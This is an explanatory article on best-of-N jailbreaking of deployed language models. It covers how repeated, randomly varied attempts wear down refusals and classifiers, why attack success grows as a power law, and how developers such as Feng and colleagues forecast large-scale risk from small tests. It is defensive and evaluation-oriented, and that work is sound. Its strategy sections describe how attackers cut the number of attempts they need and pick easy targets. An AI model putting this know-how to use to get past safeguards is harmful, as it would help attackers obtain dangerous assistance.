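# Defending deployed AI models against attackers who can try thousands of times

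## What does an attacker gain by trying the same request thousands of times?

Companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google offer large language models through chat applications and through programming interfaces (APIs), which let customers' software send queries automatically. The companies train these models to refuse requests for help with serious harm, such as building weapons or breaking into computers, and many add further checks around the models. A method of getting past these protections is called a jailbreak. Someone typing into a chat window may give up after a dozen phrasings, but a script connected to an API can try ten thousand, so a protection that stops nearly every attempt may still fail against the script.

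### Why a refusal is a matter of chance

A model writes its answer in tokens, which are words or fragments of words. At each step it assigns a probability to every token that could come next, and the software picks one. A setting called temperature controls how random the pick is. At temperature 0 the software always takes the most likely token, and at temperature 1 it picks in proportion to the model's probabilities. The model generates refusals the same way. Safety training makes a refusal by far the most likely response to most harmful requests, but other responses keep some probability.

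In *The Instability of Safety*, Larsen (2025) gave 876 plainly worded harmful prompts to four small open models, twenty times each, using four temperatures and five random seeds (numbers that fix the random choices in sampling). A judge, which is an automated or human grader, labelled each response a refusal, a partial answer or full compliance. Depending on the model, between 18% and 28% of the prompts got more than one label across the twenty runs, even though the wording stayed the same. Some of this variation is less alarming than it sounds, because it includes changes from a refusal to a hedged partial answer, and labels varied far more for requests for copyrighted text than for any other kind.

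Small changes in wording also shift the odds. A misspelled word or stray capital letter gives the model a different sequence of tokens, and therefore different probabilities, even though a human would read the same question. An attacker can therefore vary the wording of a request as well as resubmit the same text.

Some terms make this precise. A request is one harmful thing an attacker wants from the model, such as one item in a test set. An attempt is one query sent in pursuit of that request, together with the response it returns. The per-attempt success rate, p, is the probability that one attempt at a given request gets a harmful response past all defences. One attempt fails with probability 1 − p. If attempts are independent and p stays the same, N attempts all fail with probability (1 − p) to the power N, so the chance of at least one success is

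1 − (1 − p)^N

If each attempt at a request has a 0.1% chance of succeeding, the system stops 999 attempts in 1,000 on average. The chance that 1,000 attempts all fail is 0.999 to the power 1,000, or about 37%, so the attacker has about a 63% chance of succeeding at least once.

| Per-attempt success rate (p) | 100 attempts | 1,000 attempts | 10,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 63% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |
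| 0.1% | 10% | 63% | over 99.9% |
| 0.01% | 1% | 10% | 63% |

For a single request, a defence that makes each attempt ten times less likely to succeed forces the attacker to make ten times as many attempts. That may help a lot if attempts are expensive, but very little if each one costs a fraction of a cent.

Rates this low are also hard to detect. Twenty runs of a prompt with a 0.1% success rate have only about a 2% chance of producing a success, so some of the prompts that Larsen's models refused all twenty times may well work with more attempts.

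Test sets contain many requests, each with its own p. *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* (Feng, Liu and colleagues, 2026) defines the attack success rate at N attempts, or ASR@N, as the expected share of requests on which at least one of N attempts succeeds. Most safety benchmarks report something close to ASR@1, which is the average of p over the set and doesn't show how p varies between requests. Suppose two models each have an ASR@1 of 1% on a set of 1,000 requests. Model A complies with each request in 1% of attempts, while Model B always complies with ten of the requests and never with the other 990. A tester who tries each request once cannot tell the models apart, but after 1,000 attempts per request, Model A will have complied at least once with almost every request and Model B with only the same ten.

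The ranking of attack methods can also change with the number of attempts. Feng and colleagues found that, on a single attempt against OpenAI's GPT-4.1-mini, random changes to the text did worse than ADV-LLM, a more elaborate way of generating attack prompts. By 15 attempts, the random changes did better.

### What an attempt has to get past

An attacker normally needs an account to use a commercial model, and the provider can vary what each account may do. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes a stricter setting for accounts that the company assesses as higher risk. In this setting, the model refuses a wider range of risky cybersecurity requests.

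The attempt then goes through an input check. This is usually a classifier, a separate system that reads inputs, outputs or whole exchanges and blocks those it classifies as harmful. If the input passes, the model itself may refuse. If the model complies, a classifier may still block the answer before it reaches the attacker. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes such classifiers around Claude Fable 5, a model released in June 2026. They check for both harmful requests and harmful output, and when they block a request, the system passes it to an older, weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8.

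The per-attempt success rate, p, is therefore the chance of passing the input check, times the chance that the model complies with an input that has passed, times the chance that the resulting answer passes the output check. If each of the three layers lets through one in ten of the attempts that reach it, p is 0.1%. A provider cannot just multiply failure rates measured separately for each layer, because the inputs that pass one layer may be unusually easy or hard for the next to stop. Text garbled enough to pass a classifier may be too garbled to draw a useful answer, which makes the combined layers stronger than the separate figures suggest. A disguise that fools both the classifier and the model makes them weaker than those figures suggest.

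Providers can keep checking a conversation after the model has answered. *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) describes a system at Anthropic that asks the model, after each response, to assess the conversation for misuse and give it a priority score for human review. The system can't recall an answer the attacker has already read, but it can flag the attempt as suspicious, and enough flags may lead the provider to restrict or close the account. The formula above assumes that attempt number 5,000 has the same chance of success as attempt number 1. Providers can make that assumption false by monitoring at the account level, where they judge a user by the pattern of many attempts.

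### The best-of-N study

*Best-of-N Jailbreaking* (Hughes, Price and colleagues, December 2024) is the best-known measurement of how much repetition helps an attacker. The researchers took 159 requests from HarmBench, a public collection of harmful requests for testing models. They sent each one to a model repeatedly, with small random changes to the text, such as altered capitalisation, and stopped at the first success or after 10,000 attempts. This method, called a best-of-N attack, needs no access to the model's internals and does not use failed attempts to guide later ones.

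With one plain attempt per request, Claude 3.5 Sonnet gave a harmful answer to one request in 159 (0.6%). This rose to 41% after 100 varied attempts per request and 78% after 10,000. GPT-4o reached 50% after 100 attempts, which cost $9, and 89% after 10,000. Gemini 1.5 Pro, which answered none of the plain requests, reached 50%. The study, *Best-of-N Jailbreaking* (Hughes, Price and colleagues, 2025), later appeared at NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. That version reports similar success against o1, an OpenAI model that reasons at length before it answers.

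Most of the gain came from varying the text. Hughes and colleagues also repeated the unaltered requests 500 times at temperature 1, and on the strongest model from each of the three companies, the varied versions succeeded between 3.5 and 22 times as often as the repeats. The particular variations seem to have mattered little. When the researchers repeated a text that had worked, it produced a harmful answer only about 30% of the time at temperature 1, and they found no meaningful link between the kind of change and the content of the request. Temperature mattered less than one might expect, because varied wording supplies randomness even when the model's sampling adds almost none.

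The grading pushes the figures both up and down. Hughes and colleagues generously counted a response as a success if it gave any information relevant to the request, even if it was incomplete. But they ended a run once the automated judge reported a success. If a human reviewer then overruled the judge, they recorded the request as unbroken, even though the attack might have succeeded with more attempts.

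The shape of the curve has had more influence than any single percentage. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's failure share, the share of requests that survive N attempts, fell from 59% after 100 attempts to 22% after 10,000. At that pace, each tenfold increase in attempts breaks about four in ten of the remaining requests. If all 159 requests had been equally hard, the formula for a single request would apply to the whole set, and an attacker who broke 41% of them within 100 attempts would have broken more than 99% within 1,000.

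Hughes and colleagues fitted the curve with a power law, −log(ASR@N) = a × N^(−b). Feng and colleagues note that when ASR@N is close to 1, −log(ASR@N) nearly equals the failure share, so the fit implies a failure share of about a × N^(−b), with b setting how fast it falls. The failure share falls slowly because requests differ so widely in difficulty. Biroli (2026), in *Escaping Alignment*, disputes that the curve is a clean power law, finding that the exponent drifts as N grows, but agrees that the success rate keeps rising.

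These results are partly out of date because most of the models in the study had little beyond safety training that the attack had to beat. Hughes and colleagues switched off the optional safety filter on Google's Gemini models, reasoning that an attacker would do the same, and left testing providers' input and output classifiers to future work. They did attack two systems with stronger protection. The attack succeeded on 52% of requests against a version of Meta's Llama 3 trained with circuit breakers, which disrupt the model's internal processing when it turns towards harmful content. It succeeded on 67% against Cygnet, a commercial system that combines circuit breakers with undisclosed defences, after the researchers had adjusted the instructions that accompany each query. In the experiment, a failed attempt carried no penalty beyond its price.

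Some developers now limit what most users can do with their strongest models. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 describes one model released in two forms, and the form for general use has extra safeguards in biology and cybersecurity. OpenAI restricts the most advanced cybersecurity abilities of its Astra model to a smaller group of users.

Providers also test models against repeated attempts. In the section of OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) on attackers who adapt over a conversation, the model passes a test of n attempts only if it avoids giving unsafe help in all n. OpenAI runs this test on the model without its production classifiers, so the result covers only one layer of defense and is little guide to how the deployed system would handle a customer's script.

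Some deployed models resist attack better than others. FAR.AI, an AI safety research organisation, tested four current models under identical conditions for *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026). Breaking Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro cost less than $300 each, while the safeguards of Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol withstood the attack. Passing one test does not make a model unbreakable. Amazon researchers had found a way around some of Fable 5's safeguards the month before. Anthropic judged that bypass minor and trained a new classifier against it, but concedes that full robustness is probably impossible for any model.

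### What the attacker is after

Repetition helps some attackers more than others. Someone who needs one particular answer, such as the missing step in a procedure, depends on that request's p, the chance that a single attempt succeeds. A thousand attempts will probably be enough if p is 0.1%, but no number will be enough if p is zero, even if the model answers other requests freely. For this attacker, ASR@N is the chance that a request drawn at random from the test set can be broken within the budget.

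An attacker who will accept any success from a large set of requests is much harder to stop than one who needs a particular request to work. Examples include a person looking for an embarrassing screenshot and a criminal searching a long list of software for one usable flaw. Such an attacker can spread attempts across all the requests instead of persisting with a difficult one. Trying each of K requests once, with an average success rate of p̄, yields at least one success with a probability of at least 1 − e^(−K × p̄). For 1,000 requests and an average of 0.1%, that is 63%, even if 990 of the requests are impossible to break, as long as the other ten bring the average up to 0.1%. The defender therefore has to find and fix the requests that are easiest to break, because making the hardest ones harder barely lowers the average.

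An attacker may also be looking for a reusable prompt, or universal jailbreak. In *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk on the work of the UK AI Security Institute, Davies distinguishes a one-off harmful remark from a method that consistently draws out accurate harmful information over the many exchanges a serious project needs. If a project needs twenty separate answers and each attempt has a 0.1% chance of success, getting them all takes about 20,000 attempts on average. With a prompt that works half the time, it takes about forty.

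Finding such a prompt takes skill, and attackers learn from each failure, so the attempts are not independent and the formula does not describe the search. Davies instead measures how long the search takes. The institute's team needed about ten minutes to break one model and over seven hours to break another released six months later, though it had broken every model it had tested. Davies credits the improvement mainly to deliberate investment in safeguards.

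Attackers can also reduce the number of attempts they need by combining repetition with a reusable text. Hughes and colleagues placed one such text before each request to Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The text alone succeeded on only 6.3% of the requests in the set, but adding it to the best-of-N attack cut the attempts needed for a 74% success rate from about 6,000 to 274.

Anthropic's draft scale for grading jailbreaks, proposed in a follow-up post on Fable 5's safeguards, treats reuse as a large part of severity. It scores a technique partly by how many distinct tasks it works on and partly by how much human effort it takes to turn into a working attack. A method that needs skilled prompting and many retries is rated less severe on the effort measure. This makes sense when a person does the retrying, but it fits a best-of-N attack poorly, because that attack makes many retries with almost no human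 effort.

All of these attackers send their own queries, so a provider can charge them, slow them down or block them. Other attackers plant instructions in a web page or an email and wait for someone else's AI agent, a model that acts on a user's behalf, to read them. The account that the provider could suspend in response then belongs to the victim.

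## Why does success across many requests grow roughly as a power law?

For a single request, the chance that every attempt fails decays exponentially, falling by the same factor with each extra batch of attempts of the same size. At a 1% success rate per attempt, that chance is 37% after 100 attempts, 13% after 200 and 5% after 300. The best-of-N curves fall much more slowly. For Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the failure share, meaning the share of requests on which every attempt failed, fell only from 59% to 22% between 100 and 10,000 attempts per request. Under a power law, the failure share drops by a fixed factor each time the attacker multiplies the number of attempts by a fixed amount, such as ten.

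Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, ask how exponential decay on every request can result in a power law on average. Brown and colleagues had found the same kind of curve in 2024 when language models made up to 10,000 attempts at each problem in a set of mathematics problems, so safety training cannot be the general cause. The explanation is the spread of difficulty across requests, but the spread has to take a particular form among the hardest requests, and that form sets the exponent.

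### Easy requests break first

An invented test set illustrates the mechanism. Half of its requests have a 10% chance of succeeding on each attempt, a quarter have a 1% chance, an eighth have a 0.1% chance, and so on without end. The table gives the percentage of each group that survives repeated attempts.

| Per-attempt success rate (p) | Share of the set | After 10 attempts | After 100 | After 1,000 | After 10,000 |
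|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 50% | 35% | under 0.1% | under 0.1% | under 0.1% |
| 1% | 25% | 90% | 37% | under 0.1% | under 0.1% |
| 0.1% | 12.5% | 99% | 90% | 37% | under 0.1% |
| 0.01% | 6.25% | 99.9% | 99% | 90% | 37% |
| All harder groups | 6.25% | over 99.9% | 99.9% | 99% | 95% |
| **Whole set (failure share)** | 100% | 65% | 33% | 16% | 8% |

Each group with a single rate decays exponentially, but the bottom row halves with each tenfold increase in attempts. After 100 attempts, the attack has broken nearly all of the 10% group, most of the 1% group and little of the rest. With ten times as many attempts, the same pattern appears one group further down. Each group is half the size of the one before, so the surviving share also halves. This gives a power law with an exponent of about 0.30, since 10 to the power −0.30 is about one half. If each group were a tenth the size of the one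 before, the exponent would be 1.

### From the average to the exponent

Real requests do not come in neat groups, so the general argument uses a density, f(p), which describes how thickly the requests cluster around each success rate p. The failure share is the average of (1 − p)^N over the set:

1 − ASR@N = ∫ (1 − p)^N f(p) dp, with p running from 0 to 1

For small p, (1 − p)^N is close to e^(−Np), which is nearly 1 when p is well below 1/N and nearly 0 when p is well above it. The share of requests that still fail after N attempts is therefore roughly the share whose success rate is below 1/N. On Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 22% of requests (about 35 of the 159) still failed after 10,000 attempts. By this rule, those requests mostly had success rates below about one in 10,000.

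Now suppose that near zero the density behaves like a power of p, so that f(p) ≈ C × p^(b−1) for some constants C and b. Adding up the density from 0 to 1/N gives a share of (C/b) × N^(−b), which is already a power law with exponent b. The exact calculation replaces the sharp cut-off at 1/N with the smooth curve e^(−Np). Substituting u = Np gives

∫ e^(−Np) × C p^(b−1) dp = C × N^(−b) × ∫ u^(b−1) e^(−u) du = C × Γ(b) × N^(−b)

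The last integral is the gamma function, Γ(b), which depends on b but not on N, so using the smooth curve changes only the constant. For exponents between 0 and 1, the rough count is at most 13% too high.

The exponent b describes how quickly requests become rarer as their success rate p approaches 0. The share of requests with a success rate below a small threshold is proportional to the threshold raised to the power b. Making the threshold ten times lower reduces that share to a tenth when b is 1, but only to half when b is 0.3. A small exponent therefore means that many requests almost never succeed, which is what a defender wants at large N.

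Schaeffer and colleagues prove the connection in both directions. In the formulas below, "~" means that the ratio of the two sides approaches 1.

- **Sufficiency.** If the density of success rates behaves like a power of p near zero, ASR@N follows a power law at large N. In symbols, if f(p) = C p^(b−1) plus terms that are smaller by some further power of p, then −log(ASR@N) ~ C Γ(b) N^(−b).
- **Necessity.** If ASR@N follows a power law at large N, the density must behave like a power of p near zero. In symbols, if −log(ASR@N) ~ A N^(−b), then f(p) ~ (A/Γ(b)) p^(b−1) as p approaches 0.

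The necessity theorem holds under the mild conditions that no request has a success rate of exactly zero and that the density does not oscillate wildly near zero. In both theorems, the easier requests can have any mixture of success rates.

Other densities give other curves. If every request has a success rate of at least some positive minimum, the failure share eventually falls exponentially, as it does when all requests are equally hard. *Don't Let Gains FADE* (2026), a paper on reinforcement learning, covers a case in between, in which success rates extend down to zero but the density vanishes extremely fast, like e^(−1/p), as the success rate p approaches zero. The failure share then falls faster than any power law.

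Both theorems describe what happens as N grows without limit, but every experiment stops at a finite N. *Efficient Prediction of pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models* (2025) cautions that power laws typically hold only at large numbers of attempts, and that some datasets may not follow one at all. It gives the example of a failure rate that is the sum of two power laws. The term with the larger constant and steeper exponent dominates at first, but it shrinks faster, so the shallower term eventually dominates. A small minority of hard-to-break requests can therefore determine the final slope while barely affecting the early part of the curve.

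### Two ways of writing the same curve

The theorems describe −log(ASR@N), the form that Hughes and colleagues fitted, while the derivation above describes the failure share. The two are close when ASR is high but differ more as it falls. With natural logarithms, they are 0.105 and 0.100 at an ASR of 90%, 0.69 and 0.50 at 50%, and 2.30 and 0.90 at 10%.

The difference affects fitted exponents. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's results at 100 and 10,000 attempts imply an exponent of about 0.28 for −log(ASR@N) but only 0.21 for the failure share. Schaeffer and colleagues fit a constant of 3.4 for this model, which would imply a failure share of 340% at one attempt if misapplied to 1 − ASR@N. Exponents from different papers are comparable only if the papers fit the same quantity or the success rates are already high.

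### The check on 159 requests

Schaeffer and colleagues tested this explanation on data that Hughes and colleagues had collected for 159 HarmBench requests. For each individual request, the curve fell exponentially, but the average across requests followed a power law for every model but one. Schaeffer and colleagues then plotted the distribution of single-attempt success rates. For the models with power laws, it had the long tail of very low rates that the theorems require. Even the easiest requests often had rates of only 1% or 10%, so the fitted distributions needed an adjustable upper limit.

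The fitted exponents for −log(ASR@N) ranged from 0.26 for Gemini 1.5 Pro to 0.49 for GPT-4o mini. At those exponents, halving −log(ASR@N) takes about 15 times as many attempts against Gemini 1.5 Pro and about four times as many against GPT-4o mini.

This check is weaker for jailbreaking than for mathematics problems. Brown and colleagues drew 10,000 independent attempts per mathematics problem, but Hughes and colleagues stopped at the first success on each request, which gives only a rough estimate of that request's success rate. Schaeffer and colleagues estimated each exponent from both the curve and the distribution of success rates, and the two estimates agreed less closely for jailbreaking than for mathematics. They suspect the stopping rule is the reason.

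The exception was Meta's Llama 3 8B. Its failure share fell faster than any power law, which is worse for a defender. The attack succeeded on all 159 requests within 10,000 attempts, so no very hard requests were left to slow the decline. The invented test set behaves the same way without its hardest groups. If a tester deletes every request with a success rate below 0.1%, an eighth of the set, 10,000 attempts fail on fewer than one in 100,000 of the rest.

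On any finite test set whose requests are all breakable, the failure share must eventually fall exponentially. Biroli points out that the average over a finite set is a sum of exponentials, and the slowest-decaying one eventually dominates. Once N is well past 1/p for the hardest request, that request accounts for nearly all of the remaining failure share. A measured power law is therefore a stretch in the middle of the curve. For most of the models in the best-of-N study, that stretch continued past the 10,000 attempts the researchers made. If some requests have a success rate of exactly zero, the failure share instead levels off at their share of the test set, which caps ASR@N.

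This still leaves unexplained why success rates are distributed this way. Schaeffer and colleagues conjecture that benchmark designers deliberately choose problems with a range of difficulty, and that researchers are more interested in tidy patterns such as power laws than in messy ones. Neither reason concerns how models work, so requests chosen by real attackers could produce a different curve.

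### The Beta distribution

Feng and colleagues make the argument concrete by assuming that success rates follow a Beta distribution, a standard family of densities for quantities between 0 and 1. Its density is proportional to p^(α−1) × (1 − p)^(β−1). The parameter α controls the stubborn end, near p = 0, and β controls the easy end, near p = 1. The failure share then has an exact formula:

1 − ASR@N = [Γ(α + β) / Γ(β)] × [Γ(β + N) / Γ(α + β + N)]

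For large N, this is approximately [Γ(α + β) / Γ(β)] × N^(−α). The exponent b is α, and β affects only the constant factor.

Feng and colleagues use α = 0.4 and β = 4 in their simulations, which gives an average success rate of α/(α + β), or about 9%, on a single attempt. The table compares this set of requests with one in which every request has that average rate.

| Attempts per request | ASR@N, Beta distribution | ASR@N, all requests equally hard |
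|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9% | 9% |
| 10 | 41% | 61% |
| 100 | 74% | over 99.9% |
| 1,000 | 89% | over 99.9% |
| 10,000 | 96% | over 99.9% |

Under the Beta distribution, requests that have failed j times have an average chance of α/(α + β + j) of succeeding on the next attempt. In this example the average starts at 9% and falls to 2.8% after ten failures, 0.4% after 100 and 0.04% after 1,000. It falls because the easier requests tend to succeed early and leave the group, while the difficulty of each request stays the same. After a large number of attempts N, the average is close to α/N, so the longer the attack has run, the more attempts it takes to break the next tenth of the remaining requests.

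*More Bang for the Buck* (2026) gives a reason for using a Beta distribution. The paper studies a method for attempting a set of problems on a fixed budget, dropping each problem once the model solves it. After several rounds, the success rates of the remaining problems approach a Beta distribution, provided that the original density behaved like a power of p near zero, whatever its shape elsewhere. Since only the unsolved requests matter at large N, the Beta formula can give the right exponent even if it describes the easy requests badly.

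Feng and colleagues tested the assumption on HarmBench with 10,000 attempts per request and did not stop at the first success, which avoids the weakness in the earlier data. They tested twelve combinations of three attacks, two models and two judges, and the Beta distribution passed their statistical tests in nine. They attribute the other three results to borderline test scores or to an unusual number of requests on which the attack almost always or almost never succeeded.

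### What the exponent describes

In the derivation, the exponent comes from a distribution of success rates, each of which depends on the model, the attack, the judge and the request, so it is not a measure of the model's robustness. The fits by Feng and colleagues show how much the model, the attack and the judge matter. They tested random text changes, ADV-LLM, which adds a machine-written ending to each request, and Jailbreak-R1, a model trained to rewrite requests. One judge was a classifier built for HarmBench, and the other was GPT-4.1-mini following written instructions.

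| Attack | Target model | Exponent, HarmBench classifier | Exponent, GPT-4.1-mini as judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| ADV-LLM | GPT-4.1-mini | 0.16 | 0.15 |
| Random text changes | GPT-4.1-mini | 0.37 | 0.31 |
| Jailbreak-R1 | GPT-4.1-mini | 0.99 | 0.72 |
| ADV-LLM | Llama 3.1 8B | 1.44 | 1.01 |
| Random text changes | Llama 3.1 8B | 0.81 | 0.54 |
| Jailbreak-R1 | Llama 3.1 8B | 0.64 | 0.51 |

Against GPT-4.1-mini, the choice of attack changes the exponent sixfold. GPT-4.1-mini has a lower exponent than Llama 3.1 8B under ADV-LLM and random text changes, but a higher one under Jailbreak-R1. The exponent for ADV-LLM against Llama 3.1 8B is very high, probably because ADV-LLM was trained on Llama 3 8B, a closely related model.

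Changing the judge lowers every exponent in the table, even though the attacks and models are the same. Judges can disagree much more than this. In *Escaping Alignment*, Biroli had two automated judges grade the same responses, and one flagged 4.4% as unsafe while the other flagged 0.3%. Human reviewers agreed with 14% of the first judge's flags and 79% of the second's. In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) sent 50 unaltered requests to Llama 2 7B, an older model, 100 times each. A judge that only looked for stock refusal phrases reported success on all 50, while a language model applying published scoring criteria reported success on half.

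Nguyen and colleagues note that picking the best of many responses can amplify a judge's false positives. Suppose a judge randomly marks one in 1,000 harmless responses as a success. After 1,000 attempts, it will have marked a success on about 63% of the requests that the attack never broke. These errors also make every request's measured success rate at least 0.1% per attempt, which hides the requests that are hardest to break and bends the measured curve towards exponential decay.

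The choice of requests matters just as much, since adding or removing a few that very rarely succeed can change the slope at large N. Feng and colleagues therefore describe their fitted values as specific to one set of requests and one combination of attack, model and judge.

For an attacker repeating one fixed request, the chance that every attempt fails falls exponentially, at a rate set by that request's own p, rather than as a power law. But the attacker usually does not know p, and a long run of failures is evidence that it is low. If the request were drawn at random from the Beta set above, the expected chance of success on the next attempt would be 0.4% after 100 failures, even though p itself had not changed.

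The slow power-law growth also disappears when an attacker spreads attempts across many requests and accepts any success. With α = 0.4 and β = 4, one attempt at each of a hundred different requests will almost certainly produce at least one success, while a hundred attempts at a single random request have a 74% chance of producing one.

### Why two attacks can swap rank

ASR@1 is the average success rate of a single attempt across all requests, so it depends mostly on the easy ones. At large N, the attack has already succeeded on the easy requests, and differences in ASR depend on the hard ones. An attack that does well on easy requests can therefore have a higher ASR than another attack at N = 1 but a lower one at large N.

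This happened on GPT-4.1-mini, where random text changes overtook ADV-LLM at about 15 attempts per request. Under the HarmBench classifier, the fitted parameters for ADV-LLM are α = 0.16 and β = 0.44. Because both are below 1, the success rates cluster near 0 and 1, so ADV-LLM breaks some requests nearly every time and others almost never. For random text changes, α is 0.37 and β is 2.14, which means that few requests break easily, but there are also fewer that almost never break.

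The fits imply single-attempt success rates of about 27% for ADV-LLM and 15% for random text changes. At large N, each tenfold increase in attempts breaks about 31% of the surviving requests with ADV-LLM and 57% with random text changes. After 1,000 attempts, the measured success rates were 75% and 93%, respectively. The fitted curves cross at about nine attempts instead of 15. A small error in either fit is enough to explain that difference, because the curves are close together there.

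Not every change of rank has this cause. Nguyen and colleagues compared two attacks on Vicuna, a small open model. One rewrites the request repeatedly, and the other, DeepInception, wraps it in a fictional story. Rewriting led by 32 percentage points when it could use up to 25 responses per request and DeepInception only one. With at most five responses each, rewriting trailed by 50 points. This reversal shows how much an unequal budget can distort a comparison, but it does not isolate the effect of the number of attempts, because the second comparison also limited rewriting to one separate search instead of five.

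The ranking of two models can also reverse as attempts increase. With random text changes as the attack and the HarmBench classifier as the judge, the fits by Feng and colleagues imply a single-attempt success rate of about 5% against Llama 3.1 8B and 15% against GPT-4.1-mini. A buyer who relied on ASR@1 would think Llama was nearly three times as safe. But after 1,000 attempts per request, the attack had broken 98% of requests on Llama and 93% on GPT-4.1-mini. With GPT-4.1-mini as the judge, Llama's advantage on a single attempt was even larger, but after 1,000 attempts the two models were nearly equal, with 88% of requests broken on Llama and 89% on GPT-4.1-mini.

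## Can a test of a hundred attempts predict what happens at ten thousand?

Measuring ASR@N directly at 10,000 attempts on the 159 HarmBench requests may take 1.59 million queries, and a judge has to grade every response. Few developers will do that for each new model or each change to a classifier. They can instead make perhaps a hundred attempts per request and extrapolate. This is difficult because the results at higher attempt counts depend mostly on the requests for which every test attempt failed.

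### What a hundred failures rule out

If each attempt at a request succeeds with probability p, the chance that n attempts all fail is (1 − p)^n, or about e^(−np). This drops below 5% once np exceeds 3, so after n failures in a row we can be 95% confident that p is below about 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three.

| Attempts, all failed | Upper bound on p | Chance of a success in 10,000 further attempts if p is at the bound |
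|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3% | nearly 100% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | nearly 100% |
| 10,000 | 0.03% | 95% |
| 100,000 | 0.003% | 26% |
| 3,000,000 | 0.0001% | 1% |

An attack that fails 100 times could therefore still be almost certain to succeed within 10,000 attempts. Pooling the requests doesn't help much. If 100 attempts at each of 159 requests all fail, the average p is below about 0.02%, but a single request could account for all of that, and the upper bound on p for that request is still 3%.

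A hundred attempts at one request therefore cannot, on their own, predict what happens to that request at ten thousand. To make a forecast, we have to assume that requests are related, so that we can use the ones that broke to learn something about the ones that did not.

### Forecasting for a whole set of requests

The simplest forecast assumes that each request's chance of success per attempt equals the rate observed in the test. A request that succeeded on two of 100 attempts is given a 2% chance, and one that never succeeded is predicted never to succeed, however many attempts are made. Feng and colleagues use this forecast as their baseline. On average, it underestimates the attack success rate over large numbers of attempts.

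Their own method, SABER (scaling-aware best-of-N estimation of risk), starts with n attempts at every request and a count of the successes on each. It then assumes that the success rates follow a Beta distribution and finds the parameters, α and β, that make the observed counts most probable. Because this fit works with the counts, a request with no successes in 100 attempts is evidence of a low rate, but not of a rate of zero. The last step starts from the failure share observed after n attempts and extends it with the fitted exponent:

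1 − ASR@N ≈ (1 − ASR@n) × (n/N)^α

If a quarter of the requests have still not succeeded after 100 attempts and α is 0.37, each further tenfold increase in attempts leaves 43% of the remaining requests unsuccessful. The formula then forecasts that about 11% will still fail after 1,000 attempts and 4.6% after 10,000. Starting from the share observed at 100 attempts removes β from the formula and corrects for part of any mismatch between the real success rates and the Beta distribution.

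Feng and colleagues tested SABER on the same twelve combinations of attack, model and judge they had used to check the Beta distribution. From 100 attempts per request, SABER forecast ASR at 1,000 attempts with an average error of 1.66 percentage points, compared with 12.04 for the baseline. The table shows five of the twelve combinations.

| Attack and target | Judge | Measured ASR@1,000 | Baseline forecast | SABER forecast |
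|---|---|---|---|---|
| ADV-LLM, GPT-4.1-mini | HarmBench classifier | 75.2% | 63.4% | 74.3% |
| Random text changes, GPT-4.1-mini | HarmBench classifier | 92.6% | 77.2% | 89.4% |
| Random text changes, GPT-4.1-mini | GPT-4.1-mini | 88.6% | 67.0% | 82.5% |
| Random text changes, Llama 3.1 8B | GPT-4.1-mini | 88.0% | 65.4% | 88.9% |
| Jailbreak-R1, Llama 3.1 8B | HarmBench classifier | 98.7% | 86.5% | 96.4% |

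When ASR is close to 100%, an error measured in percentage points can make a forecast look more accurate than it is. In the last row the error is only 2.3 points, but the forecast was that attacks would fail on 3.6% of requests, nearly three times the measured 1.3%. SABER's ASR forecast was too low in nine of the twelve combinations and too high in two, so it usually made the model look somewhat safer than it was.

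The method needs little data. With 50 attempts per request instead of 200, the average error at 1,000 attempts rose only from 1.3 to 2.3 points. Cutting the set from 159 requests to 40 raised it from 1.7 to 2.9. Feng and colleagues also inverted the formula to estimate how many attempts an attacker needs to reach an ASR of 95%. Using 200 attempts per request, they predicted 466, 382 and 197 for three combinations; the true numbers were 484, 320 and 223.

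SABER can also give a confidence interval, by putting the upper and lower plausible values of α into the formula. The interval accounts for sampling error but not for the possibility that the Beta distribution is the wrong shape, which matters more the further the forecast extrapolates. The main test extrapolates from 100 attempts to 1,000, a factor of ten, whereas going from 100 to 10,000 is a factor of 100.

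*Efficient Prediction of pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models* fits the same kind of model and explains why the more common method, drawing a straight line through the measured curve on logarithmic axes, does worse. Ordinary line fitting ignores that the points on the curve have correlated errors, because they all come from the same attempts, and that some points are much noisier than others. The paper also proposes using each new attempt on whichever problem currently looks hardest, because distinguishing a 25% success rate from a 75% one barely improves a forecast for large numbers of attempts. In simulations, this helped most when one problem had a success rate of one in 10,000 and all the others had rates of 10% to 30%. The experiments on real data could not separate the benefit of choosing problems this way from that of the better fit.

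### Forecasting the best prompt an attacker will find

SABER describes a set of requests under one attack. A developer may instead worry about one request, such as instructions for making a certain toxin, that thousands of users each word differently. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) address this case in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*. They measure each prompt's elicitation probability, which is the chance that a response to it shows the unwanted behaviour, and then forecast the highest such probability among many more prompts than they tested.

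The method uses extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with extremes such as record floods. For many kinds of data, the distribution of the largest value approaches one of three standard forms as the sample grows. Jones and colleagues assume one of them, the Gumbel form, after converting each probability p to a score of −log(−log p). Under that assumption, the score exceeded by one prompt in n rises linearly with log n. They fit a line to the ten highest scores in the test and extend it to larger n.

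They generated 100,000 prompts for each of 19 chemical and biological substances, then used samples of 100 to 1,000 prompts to forecast results for up to 90,000. The forecast of the highest probability was within a factor of ten of the actual value 72% of the time overall, and 86% of the time for forecasts from 900 prompts to 90,000. The average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 50. A simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the scores had an average error of 2.4 orders of magnitude and gave too low a figure 72% of the time, compared with 34% for the Gumbel method. For a safety forecast, the difference in how often the methods underestimate may matter more than the difference in average error.

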